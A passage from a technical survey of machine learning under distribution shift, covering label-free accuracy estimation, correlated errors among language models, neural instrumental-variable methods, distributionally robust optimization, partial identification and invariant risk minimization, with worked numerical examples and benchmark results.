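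Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, object that nobody can check calibration on p* without labels. In their tests, earlier methods were accurate on average but usually overestimated accuracy, and by more when the true accuracy was lower. They therefore look for an upper bound on the error. As in Rejectron, they look for a second classifier, here called the critic, that agrees with the original on inputs from p0 and disagrees with it on inputs from p*. The bound is

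error on p0 + (disagreement on p* − disagreement on p0) + sampling term

If the error on p0 is 8% and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 3% of the p0 inputs and 25% of the p* inputs, the first two parts add up to 30%. With 10,000 examples from each distribution and 99% confidence, the sampling term is 3.4 points, so the bound is 33.4%.

If the critic were the true labeling rule, the first two parts would equal the error on p*. The bound therefore assumes that the critic's disagreement with the model rises by at least as much as the true rule's would. This is plausible because the critic, unlike the true rule, is trained to make that rise large. Rosenfeld and Garg use critics that are linear functions of the network's features or outputs. Their bound held in nearly every test, including some where accuracy fell by 70%. But like Stavropoulos' benchmark, the bound does not rise if a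 new diagnostic criterion changes the labels but not the X-rays.

The bound also depends on how well the developer trains the critic, because a poorly trained critic makes the bound too optimistic. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that with more than two classes, the loss Rosenfeld and Garg used can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data. Marchant and colleagues' replacement penalizes only the probability the critic gives to the original classifier's label. In almost 80% of 130 tests, it found at least as much disagreement as the old loss. With either loss, however, when the bounds were set to fail very rarely, they failed more often than intended.

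### How accurate are the estimates?

The best method depends on the kind of shift. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) compares several estimators with a new one, which learns which regions of the space of a network's raw scores tend to contain correct predictions. The table gives each method's average error in estimating accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test data | Average confidence | Difference of confidence | ATC | ALSA (Gaussian version) |
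|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photographs) | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10C (distorted photographs) | 6.6 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100C (distorted, 100 classes) | 9.5 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Amazon reviews (different mix of subgroups) | 3.7 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Waterbirds (different mix of subgroups) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

ATC was much better than average confidence on the photographs but worse when the mix of subgroups changed. One likely reason for the worse result is that ATC uses the same threshold for every class. On Waterbirds, the network was reliably right at lower confidence for one class than for the other, so when the mix changes, the number of correct predictions below the threshold may no longer match the number of wrong ones above it.

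Correcting each class separately can make these estimates more accurate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested this on cardiac images under a severe shift, with only the two rarest classes in the test data. The correction reduced the average error of the difference-of-confidence method from 14.4 to 5.1 points, but that of ATC only from 3.2 to 3.1.

Confidence can also be misleading when a network assigns nearly all inputs to a few classes. Deng and colleagues compared 12 measures and found that those based on confidence alone, including ATC, became less reliable for some networks on photographs of bird species and on images with three-dimensional changes. Measures that also score higher when the predicted classes are varied generally did better. These measures can fail if the true mix of classes is very uneven, because a good network's predictions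 should then be uneven too.

All these estimators rely on the network whose errors they estimate. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds predictions from a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data. Its method, FRAP, uses CLIP, which matches images with text. CLIP's raw probabilities are nearly equal for all classes, so FRAP first rescales them to be about as confident as the network's. It then averages the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model, and measures how well the network's predictions match this average. As in ATC, a threshold from labeled data converts the match into an error rate.

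FRAP's average error over 18 test sets was 6.53 points with CLIP, compared with 6.72 for the best earlier method, and it was the most accurate method on six of the sets. With another foundation model, SigLIP, its average error was 7.32 points. Using a foundation model therefore helped little on average, and the choice between CLIP and SigLIP changed the error by more than FRAP's gain over the earlier method. An average error of 6.5 points is also large. If the true accuracy is 80%, a developer could estimate it as well by checking about 25 randomly chosen predictions, without assuming anything about the shift. ATC's error of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10.1 is much more useful, because matching it would take about 600 labels, but the developer would need to know in advance that the new data were of a kind that suits ATC.

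Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how much the accuracy of an estimate depends on knowing the cause of a shift. Their model predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. A fall in recorded activity could mean that users are listening less, or that a fault in the data pipeline has replaced some counts with zeros. One of their estimators, importance weighting, assumes the first explanation. The other, based on optimal transport, assumes that the recorded values have changed but the outcomes have not. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

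| True cause | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity counts replaced by zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption was right. Otherwise, it did worse than assuming that performance had not changed. Leest and colleagues recommend monitoring the pipeline itself, so that developers can reproduce known faults on old labeled data and measure their effect.

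### Shared errors among language models

Developers often use one language model to check another, and treat agreement as evidence that an answer is right. This has the same weakness as the three-classifier formula. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because shared mistakes were marked as correct.

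Later tests found stronger overlap between models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

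Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of correlation from that of accuracy. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, then

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, 8.8% of false claims are accepted by both, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, mainly with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate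 checker can therefore matter more than choosing one from a different company.

They also found a way to prove, without labels or any assumption of independence, that two models share some errors. They ask both models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. How often this happens is a lower bound on the rate of shared errors. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the lower bound alone was enough to prove that at least 11% were false.

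The bound leaves out cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones. Training a model to answer opposite claims consistently can therefore bring the bound close to zero while the model still makes many errors.

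## Do weak assumptions force simple models or cautious predictions?

Most of the methods for partially specified models described so far use linear equations or a few classes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* left open whether such models can scale to the complex problems of modern machine learning, and whether they can give more than conservative answers. The models need not be simple, since neural versions of the econometric methods now work on images, at least in simulations. Caution is harder to avoid, because a guarantee that covers every distribution near p0 soon becomes too weak to use, and the developer can strengthen it only by assuming more about the shift.

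### Moment conditions with neural networks

Suppose an airline wants to know how a new pricing policy would affect sales. Prices and sales both rise when a conference comes to town, so a network that predicts sales from past prices may predict that raising prices would increase sales. Fuel cost can serve as an instrument because it affects sales only through the price. Two-stage least squares could use this instrument, but it assumes that the effect of price is linear.

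Hartford, Lewis and colleagues (2016), in *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks*, use this example to introduce Deep IV, which replaces both stages with neural networks. Let x be the price, y the sales, z the fuel cost and h(x) the effect to learn. If the noise averages zero at every z, then

average of y at z = average of h(x) at z

The first network learns the whole distribution of prices at each fuel cost. The second network, h, is trained so that its average prediction over that distribution matches the sales. The average price alone is not enough to compute this average prediction. If the price is equally likely to be 1 or 3 and h(x) = x², the average of h is 5, but h at the average price is 4.

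Hartford and colleagues tested Deep IV in a simulated market with seven types of customer, whose sensitivity to price varied over the day. In the test data, they set prices independently of the hidden causes of sales, the kind of shift a new pricing policy produces. An ordinary network did far worse than two-stage least squares, even when the hidden causes had little influence on prices. Two-stage least squares did not improve with more data, because its linear model was wrong. Deep IV did best throughout and kept improving as data were added.

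Deep IV has to model the distribution of x, which is difficult if x is an image. An alternative is to use the moment conditions directly. The same assumption about the noise gives

average of f(z)(y − h(x)) = 0

for every function f. A flexible h may need very many of these conditions to pin it down, but Bennett, Kallus and Schnabel (2019), in *Deep Generalized Method of Moments for Instrumental Variable Analysis*, explain why the developer cannot simply impose them all. With equal weight on every possible f, the method turns into ordinary least squares of y on x, which is what the instrument was meant to avoid. The optimal weights are not available either, because n examples cannot determine them for more than n conditions.

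Their method, DeepGMM, trains a second network, the critic, to find a condition that h violates. The critic f tries to maximize the following quantity while h tries to minimize it:

average of f(z)(y − h(x)) − ¼ × average of f(z)²(y − h̃(x))²

Here h̃ is a recent copy of h. The second term stops the critic from raising the objective just by making f larger. It also gives noisy conditions less weight, as Hansen's optimal weighting does.

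In one set of experiments, the true effect was |x| and a hidden cause influenced both x and y. Bennett and colleagues converted x, z or both into digits from 0 to 9, then replaced each digit with a randomly chosen handwritten image of that digit. They trained on 20,000 examples. The table gives the mean squared error in estimating the true effect, with the outcomes scaled to have variance 1.

| Method | z is a picture | x is a picture | Both are pictures |
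|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Two-stage least squares with a penalty | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Neural network with fixed moment conditions | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Deep IV | 0.11 | failed to run | failed to run |
| DeepGMM | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

DeepGMM can therefore use inputs with 784 pixels. But each picture stands for a single digit, so the experiment does not show that the method can learn a complicated effect. When x and z were plain numbers, two-stage least squares with polynomials had an error of 0.04, almost as low as DeepGMM's 0.03 and lower than Deep IV's 0.10.

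Bennett and colleagues prove that DeepGMM converges to the true effect if the conditions identify it and training comes close to solving the game between the two networks, which it may not. *Learning Deep Features in Instrumental Variable Regression* (2020) warns that such games can be less stable than two-stage methods, and its own method learns neural features within the two stages. *Instrumental Variable Regression via Kernel Maximum Moment Loss* (2020) takes the critic from a kernel family, so the worst violation can be calculated with a formula and there is no game to solve. This method did well on all three picture tests with 10,000 examples when h was a neural network, but when h was a kernel model it succeeded only when z alone was a picture.

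### Why the equations are hard to solve

An instrument reveals only averages of h, and averaging smooths out detail. Suppose x = z + u, where u is normally distributed with variance 1 and independent of z, and h contains a ripple, sin(3x). The average of the ripple at z is

exp(−9/2) × sin(3z) = 0.011 sin(3z)

Only about 1% of the ripple remains in the averages. To recover h, the developer has to multiply what remains by 90, which multiplies the sampling error by 90 too. Estimating the ripple to a given precision therefore takes about 8,100 times as much data as it would if the developer could observe it directly. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed, because a tiny change in the data can cause a large change in the solution. If u had a standard deviation of 0.1, 96% of the ripple would remain and the problem would be easy.

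Some treatment effects can't be determined with any amount of data. If the instrument is whether a patient was offered treatment, it provides only two average outcomes, one with the offer and one without, which aren't enough to determine the effects of three different doses. Hartford and colleagues cite a "completeness" condition that rules out such cases by requiring that any function of the treatment that averages zero at every value of the instrument is itself zero.

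More flexible networks cannot restore information that averaging has removed. *Demystifying Spectral Feature Learning for Instrumental Variable Regression* (Meunier, Moulin and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a method that learns the patterns in x that survive averaging best. The method works well if the instrument is strong and h consists mainly of those patterns. With a weaker instrument, the patterns fade faster and the method needs much more data. If h consists mainly of other patterns, the method fails no matter how strong the instrument is.

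This last failure can occur because the method chooses its patterns without using the outcome, y. *Outcome-Aware Spectral Feature Learning for Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) therefore includes the outcome when learning them. It reports gains where the earlier method fails, including on a harder version of an image benchmark, but these tests still use synthetic or partly synthetic data.

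A developer who needs only one number can avoid much of this difficulty. Double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues proposed in 2016, estimates a single effect θ in

y = θx + g(c) + noise

where c is a possibly long list of recorded characteristics and g can be any function. One model predicts y from c, another predicts x from c, and the developer regresses the first model's errors on the second's, using data that neither model trained on. Suppose θ is 1, the part of x that c cannot predict has variance 1, and each model is typically off by 0.1. The bias in θ is then at most about 0.02, because the models' mistakes affect it only through their squares and products. The models can be large networks. But the method in this form needs x to be as good as random once c is known, as Hartford and colleagues note, so it does not deal with hidden causes.

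### Guarding against every nearby distribution

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) assumes only that p* is within some distance r of p0. In the version that Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study, the developer chooses the model with the lowest worst-case risk:

minimize over models f: the largest risk of f on any q with distance(q, p0) ≤ r

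Like the partially specified models above, it makes no assumption about the form of p0. It also needs no data from p*.

The chi-square divergence is a common choice of distance. If w = q/p0 is the importance weight, the divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over p0, which equals the average of w² minus 1. A radius of r therefore allows any reweighting that gives n examples an effective sample size of at least n/(1 + r). Duchi and Namkoong use half this divergence, so their radius for the same set is half as large.

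The worst case has a simple formula. Since w averages 1,

risk on q = average of w × loss

= average loss + average of (w − 1)(loss − average loss)

≤ average loss + √(r × variance of the loss)

where the averages and the variance are over p0. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, gives the same bound. Some q reaches it exactly if the required weights are not negative, which means that the variance is at least r × (average loss − smallest loss)². *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) states the corresponding condition for a maximization problem.

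For a classifier with 10% error, the loss has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the bound on the worst-case error is 0.1 + 0.3√r, which is exact up to r = 9. At r = 1, the worst q gives each misclassified example a weight of 4 and each correct one a weight of 2/3, which makes the error 40%. At r = 9, it puts all the weight on misclassified examples.

These radii can be compared with a shift in the mean of one normally distributed input. If the mean moves by m standard deviations, the shifted distribution's chi-square divergence from p0 is exp(m²) − 1.

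| Radius r | Shift in the mean that reaches it | What 10,000 weighted examples are worth | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.47 standard deviations | 8,000 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 5,000 | 40% |
| 4 | 1.27 | 2,000 | 70% |
| 9 | 1.52 | 1,000 | 100% |

So if the set is large enough to include a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations, the bound on the error is 100%, which is uninformative. With many inputs, a smaller shift in each is enough. If ten independent inputs each move by half a standard deviation, the divergence is about 11. In the earlier bell-curve example, by contrast, a correct linear model had almost no extra error after a shift of 3 standard deviations. DRO does not use such structure, so its set includes the distribution that puts all the weight on the classifier's mistakes, however unlikely that distribution is.

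Like importance weighting, DRO with this distance cannot handle a shift in inputs from [0,1] to [1,2], whatever the radius. Sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, can include such new inputs, but Duchi and Namkoong note that these sets are harder to compute with.

### Robust training may choose the same classifier

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) shows that when DRO's guarantee is weak, it may also fail to find a more robust classifier. The worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error and increases with it until the worst-case error reaches 100%. At radius 1, for example, a classifier with 10% error has a worst-case error of 40%, and one with 12% error has a worst-case error of 44.5%. Minimizing the worst-case error therefore selects the classifier that is best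 on p0.

In practice, developers train with a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, so the result can differ. But Hu and colleagues prove that for two classes, a solution of robust training also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss, which gives more influence to examples the model gets badly wrong, including mislabeled ones. For regression with the same loss in training and use, DRO can produce a more robust model, but it is still sensitive to outliers.

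A set with a very small radius is used to protect against an unlucky sample from p0 rather than against a shift. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) uses DRO with such a set as a practical way to penalize the variance of the loss, which reduces errors due to finite training data.

### Smaller sets and better radii

One way to avoid excessive caution is to exclude shifts that the developer considers implausible. In the clinic example, the share of X-rays with a shadow rose from 12.5% to 35%, a chi-square divergence of 0.46. The predictor's error in training was 6.5%. If patients can be reweighted in any way within that divergence, the worst-case error is 23%. If only the share of X-rays with a shadow can change, the worst-case error is 14%, the same as the covariate-shift estimate in the earlier table.

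The tighter bound relies on covariate shift. In the table's concept-shift case, the predictor's error was 26%, which exceeds even the wider bound. The joint distribution of X-rays and diagnoses had shifted by about 0.95, but the clinic could observe only the shift of 0.46 in the X-rays. The developer therefore cannot determine from unlabeled data which radius is large enough.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) notes that little work on distributionally robust optimization (DRO) targets particular types of shift. One exception is a method that guards against poor performance on the worst-case subpopulation, defined by a chosen set of input variables. Hu and colleagues also recommend adding assumptions about the structure of the shift.

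Another reply is to fit the set to past shifts, as a guide to future ones. Duchi and Namkoong suggest dividing the training data into deliberately different validation sets, for instance by outcome, and choosing a radius that works well across them.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, show what the right radius gains. They bound a robust model's excess loss on p* by

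L × (distance from p* to the nearest distribution in the set) + a penalty that grows with r + terms that do not depend on r

where the distance is Wasserstein and L limits how fast the loss can change with the input. If p* is at distance 4, ordinary training has 4L as its first term. A radius of 3 reduces this to L and a radius of 4 removes it, but anything larger only adds to the penalty.

They also simulated ten stores that order stock before knowing demand, which turns out higher than in the training data. When DRO assumed a smaller increase than the true one, it generally cost less than ordinary training. When it assumed a larger increase and advance orders were cheap, the stores ordered far too much, and DRO cost substantially more than ordinary training. Their theory supports using DRO when the developer knows the size of a shift but not its direction.

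### Reporting a range

A developer can report every value that fits the data and the assumptions instead of making one cautious prediction. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as partial identification. Suppose the clinic confirms the diagnoses of 70% of its January patients and finds that the predictor was wrong about 8% of them, or 5.6% of all patients. The predictor could be right about all the other patients or wrong about all of them, so its overall error rate is between 5.6% and 35.6%. Confirming a larger share of the diagnoses would narrow the range, but a larger clinic with the same share of unconfirmed patients would have a range just as wide.

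The range can be enough for a decision. If the clinic's rule is to stop using the predictor when its error exceeds 5%, the clinic should stop. If the limit is 20%, the clinic needs another assumption to decide. For example, if errors are at most twice as common among the unconfirmed patients as among the confirmed ones, the upper end of the range falls to 10.4% and the clinic can continue.

The same approach works for an instrument that may be slightly invalid. In the earlier example with x = z + u, a direct effect of z on y adds its full size to the estimated slope. If the estimate is 1.5 and the direct effect is between −0.2 and 0.2, the true slope is between 1.3 and 1.7. With the weak instrument, x = 0.1z + u, the range is −0.5 to 3.5. This wide range is correct, because the data and the assumption do not determine even the sign of the effect.

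### Does robust training help on real shifts?

The evidence for DRO is mixed at best. Duchi and Namkoong report that in their experiments it often did better than ordinary training on hard cases and unknown subpopulations, with moderately worse average performance. They also point out that it isn't guaranteed to improve on ordinary training under shifts other than the worst case.

Broader comparisons have found little benefit from DRO. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), DRO, an ordinary neural network and CatBoost (a method based on decision trees) all fell from 98.8% to 92.5% accuracy under shift when predicting sepsis. When predicting unemployment, their accuracies under shift were 96.1%, 96.0% and 96.2% respectively. If few patients have sepsis, a model could score well by almost never predicting it, so accuracy may hide some differences between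 the methods.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 45 methods on 172 pairs of training and test distributions from eight tabular datasets. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the training settings affected performance more than the shape or radius of the DRO set.

An earlier version of that study, Liu, Wang and colleagues' *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, and attributed at least 80% of these falls mainly to changes in p(y|x). DRO was competitive in three of the seven main settings and did worse in the others. It improved notably when tuned on labeled data from p*, which suggests that the usual sets are poorly matched to real shifts. However, the DRO methods all used neural networks, while the strongest ordinary methods used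 decision trees, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of robust training.

Knowing why the distribution had changed helped more than guarding against every change. A model trained to predict high incomes in California lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, mostly because p(y|x) differed. The largest differences were among educated people in jobs such as management and teaching. Liu and colleagues suspected that language was a factor, so they added each person's English proficiency to the inputs, which reduced the drop to 2.1 points. This assumes less than covariate shift on the original inputs, because the relation between inputs and income has to stay the same only among people with similar English proficiency. Adding the same variable did not significantly improve accuracy when they applied the California model to South Dakota.

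## Does training on several distributions carry over to a new one?

A developer with labeled data from several sources can see how distributions have differed in the past, and so need not guard against every nearby distribution. Each source, such as a hospital, is called a domain. In domain generalization, the developer has labeled examples from every training domain but no data from the new domain where the model has to work. In domain adaptation, the developer can also train on unlabeled inputs from the new domain (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020).

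### What counts as success

Write R(f, e) for the risk of model f in domain e. A developer can aim for a low value of

- average risk: the average of R(f, e) over a population of domains
- worst-case risk: the largest R(f, e) over a set of possible domains
- quantile risk: the level τ such that R(f, e) ≤ τ with probability at least 1 − γ when e is a random new domain

These goals can favor different models. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) compares a steady model that has an error of 30% in every domain with an uneven one that has an error of 0% in half of the domains and 50% in the rest. The uneven model has a lower average error, 25%, but a higher worst-case error. If each domain is a hospital that cannot accept an error above 30%, the steady model is acceptable at every hospital and the uneven one at only half of them.

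Average and quantile risk assume that the new domain comes from the same population as the training domains. A developer who trains on city hospitals and then sells to rural ones breaks this assumption. Worst-case risk doesn't require a population of domains, but the developer has to specify which domains are possible. The set may contain only mixtures of the training domains, so that only their proportions can change. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) calls this subpopulation shift. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) allows a much larger set, which includes any change to the system that keeps the noise within limits and doesn't alter the average outcome given its direct causes.

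### Five objectives and the colored digits

Arjovsky and colleagues' best-known experiment shows how the main training methods differ. They put handwritten digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in another, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a rule based on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They also colored each digit red or green so that color agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

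Pooled empirical risk minimization (pooled ERM) ignores which domain an example came from and minimizes

average of R(f, e) over the training domains

Following color gives errors of 10% and 20%, an average of 15%, while following shape gives 25%. Pooled ERM therefore learns color.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes

largest R(f, e) over the training domains

Minimizing the risk on the worst training domain protects against a change in the domains' proportions, because no mixture of them can have a higher risk than the worst one. But color is still the better choice, with a worst-case error of 20%, because no mixture of these two domains makes color misleading.

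Domain-adversarial training, which Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues developed, splits the model into features φ(x) and a classifier w. The developer also trains an adversary to guess the domain from the features, and chooses φ and w to minimize

average of R(w∘φ, e) − λ × (lowest loss the adversary can reach)

where w∘φ means applying w to the features. This can remove a scanner's brand mark from the features, but it has no reason to remove color, since about half of the digits are red in both training domains.

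Matching the features can also do harm. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia at one hospital and 40% at another. If the features have the same distribution at both, the classifier flags the same share of patients at both, so its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 30%. A variant avoids this problem by matching the features separately within each class. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this variant could in principle solve the colored digits problem too, though it would fail if the mix of digits changed between domains.

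Their own method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every domain:

minimize the sum of R(w∘φ, e) over the training domains, where w must be the best classifier on φ in each of them

Color does not meet this condition, because a red digit's chance of belonging to a given class differs between the two domains. Shape does meet it. The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version of IRM minimizes

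sum over the training domains of [R(f, e) + λ × (slope of R(w·f, e) in w, at w = 1)²]

Here w is a single number that multiplies the model's output. A slope of zero means that scaling the output slightly up or down would not reduce the risk in that domain.

Risk extrapolation, which David Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalizes differences in risk:

average of R(f, e) + β × variance of R(f, e) across the training domains

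Color has errors of 10% and 20% and shape has 25% in both domains, so a large enough β favors shape.

Arjovsky and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

IRM avoided most of the damage without anyone specifying that color was the problem. But its settings came from a random search over 50 trials and included a penalty weight of about 91,000, according to *Fishr* (2021). *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied Arjovsky and colleagues' code to a different set of colored digits, on which IRM never did better than ERM.

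### How the penalty finds a cause

A regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows why two domains can be enough. Let x₁ be a cause of the outcome and x₂ an effect of it:

x₁ = noise with variance s

y = x₁ + noise with variance s

x₂ = y + noise with variance 1

The two training domains have s = 10 and s = 20. Pooled least squares gives f = 0.06x₁ + 0.94x₂, with a mean squared error just below 1 in both domains. The causal rule, f = x₁, has errors of 10 and 20. But if the variance of the noise in x₂ is 100 in a new domain where s = 10, the pooled rule's error rises to about 88, while the causal rule's stays at 10.

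For any rule f = ax₁ + bx₂, the slope in IRM's penalty is zero when

s × [(a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b)] = b²

Many rules satisfy this for one value of s. A rule satisfies it for two values only if both sides are zero, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The rule with a = 1, which is the causal rule, has the lower risk, so IRM chooses it.

Risk extrapolation does badly here. The causal rule's risks have a variance of 25, while the pooled rule's risks, 0.92 and 0.96, hardly vary, so the penalty favors the pooled rule, which relies on x₂. Penalizing differences in risk makes sense only if the outcome is about equally noisy in every domain.

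If the new domain resembles the old ones, the causal rule that IRM chooses has 10 to 20 times the error of the pooled rule. Instrumental variables involve the same trade-off.

### How many domains does it take?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, argue that IRM usually needs more training domains than are available. In their model, an input combines invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way everywhere, with k environmental features, whose averages for each label vary by domain. For linear models with unlimited data in each training domain, they prove that IRM finds the best invariant rule if there are more than k domains, apart from degenerate cases. With k or fewer, some rule that uses environmental features meets IRM's condition and has a lower training risk than the best invariant rule, so IRM selects it instead.

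Suppose images have two environmental features, brightness and contrast, each with noise of variance 1. Among ill patients, brightness averages 1 and contrast 3 at one hospital, while brightness averages 3 and contrast 1 at another. Healthy patients have the same averages with a minus sign. The sum of the two features then averages 4 for ill patients and −4 for healthy ones at both hospitals, so it looks like a perfectly invariant sign of disease. Data from a third hospital, with averages of 2 and 1, would show that it isn't, because the sum for ill patients there averages 3. Real images may have thousands of environmental features, and few developers have data from thousands of hospitals.

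Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a more serious failure of IRM with nonlinear models. They construct a model that follows the invariant rule near the training data and ERM's rule everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, it can depart from the invariant rule on fewer than four in a million training inputs, so IRM's penalty is tiny. In a new domain far enough from the old ones, it matches ERM on nearly all inputs. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label, it can be wrong almost every time. IRM therefore works for nonlinear models only if the training domains roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ERM would work too.

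Arjovsky and colleagues partly anticipated the objection about the number of domains. They called their theorem, which requires even more domains, pessimistic and reported that two are often enough. In their simulations, with three training domains and ten non-causal inputs, IRM recovered the causal relation better than ERM in all eight settings. This result is consistent with Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem because the simulated domains differed in their noise levels, as in the regression example, while the theorem concerns averages that can vary in k directions. The number of domains needed therefore depends on how the domains differ, which a developer may not know.

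Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar guarantee for nonlinear models. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) took up that case with a causal approach. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove only that a bad solution exists, and ordinary training may be unlikely to find a network that switches rules just outside the training data. This defense of IRM is reasonable, but it relies on how networks happen to learn, because IRM's objective does not rule out the bad solution.

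IRM's practical penalty is also weak because it checks only whether scaling the predictor's output would help. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives an example with two-bit inputs in which a version of IRM based on this check chooses a worse predictor than ERM does.

Fewer domains may be enough if the new one is a random draw from the same population. Suppose the clinic tests a finished model at five randomly chosen hospitals. If the model works at all five, the clinic can be 95% confident only that it fails at no more than 45% of hospitals. To lower that figure to 5%, the clinic would need to test the model at 59 hospitals without a failure.

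A model that the developer chooses during training needs a stronger guarantee, because some candidate may do well at the training hospitals by luck. Dwork and colleagues analyze a form of group DRO that picks the model with the lowest worst-domain training error. They assume that some model in the family has an error comfortably below τ in every domain. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new domains in which the chosen model's error exceeds τ is at most of order

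(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

where n is the number of training domains. The quantity d, which they call the domain shattering dimension, is the largest number of domains that the family can split in every possible way into clear successes and failures. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors if the set of possible domains is slightly larger.

If all domains are similar enough, d is 1. In general, d is at most proportional to the family's VC dimension, which in a big network is far too large for the bound to be useful. The formula also shows why more examples cannot replace more domains. One *WILDS* dataset has 455,954 images of tissue from only five hospitals. The images allow a precise estimate of a model's error at each hospital, but they provide little evidence about its error at a sixth.

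### DomainBed and WILDS

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of domain generalization methods, often with different datasets, networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, with seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including pooled ERM, group DRO, domain-adversarial training and IRM. They held out one domain at a time and trained on the rest, tried 20 random settings for each algorithm, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

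No algorithm in DomainBed did better than ERM by more than one percentage point on average. DomainBed's ERM also beat the best published results on four standard datasets, including PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where it reached 85.7% and the previous best was 84.5%. Part of that gain came from using a larger network than most earlier work used. The comparison within DomainBed is more informative because its algorithms shared the same networks.

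Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They described three rules. The first is to validate on held-out examples from the training domains, and the second is to leave out each training domain in turn and validate on it. The third uses labeled data from the test domain, which they did not consider a valid way to compare methods.

The choice of rule matters a great deal for the colored digits. On held-out training examples, predicting from color is 85% accurate and predicting from shape is 75% accurate. Leaving out one training domain at a time gives the same averages. A developer who used either rule to set IRM's penalty would lower it until the network relied on color. Shape would score higher only on data from a domain where color misleads, and a developer who had such data could simply train on them.

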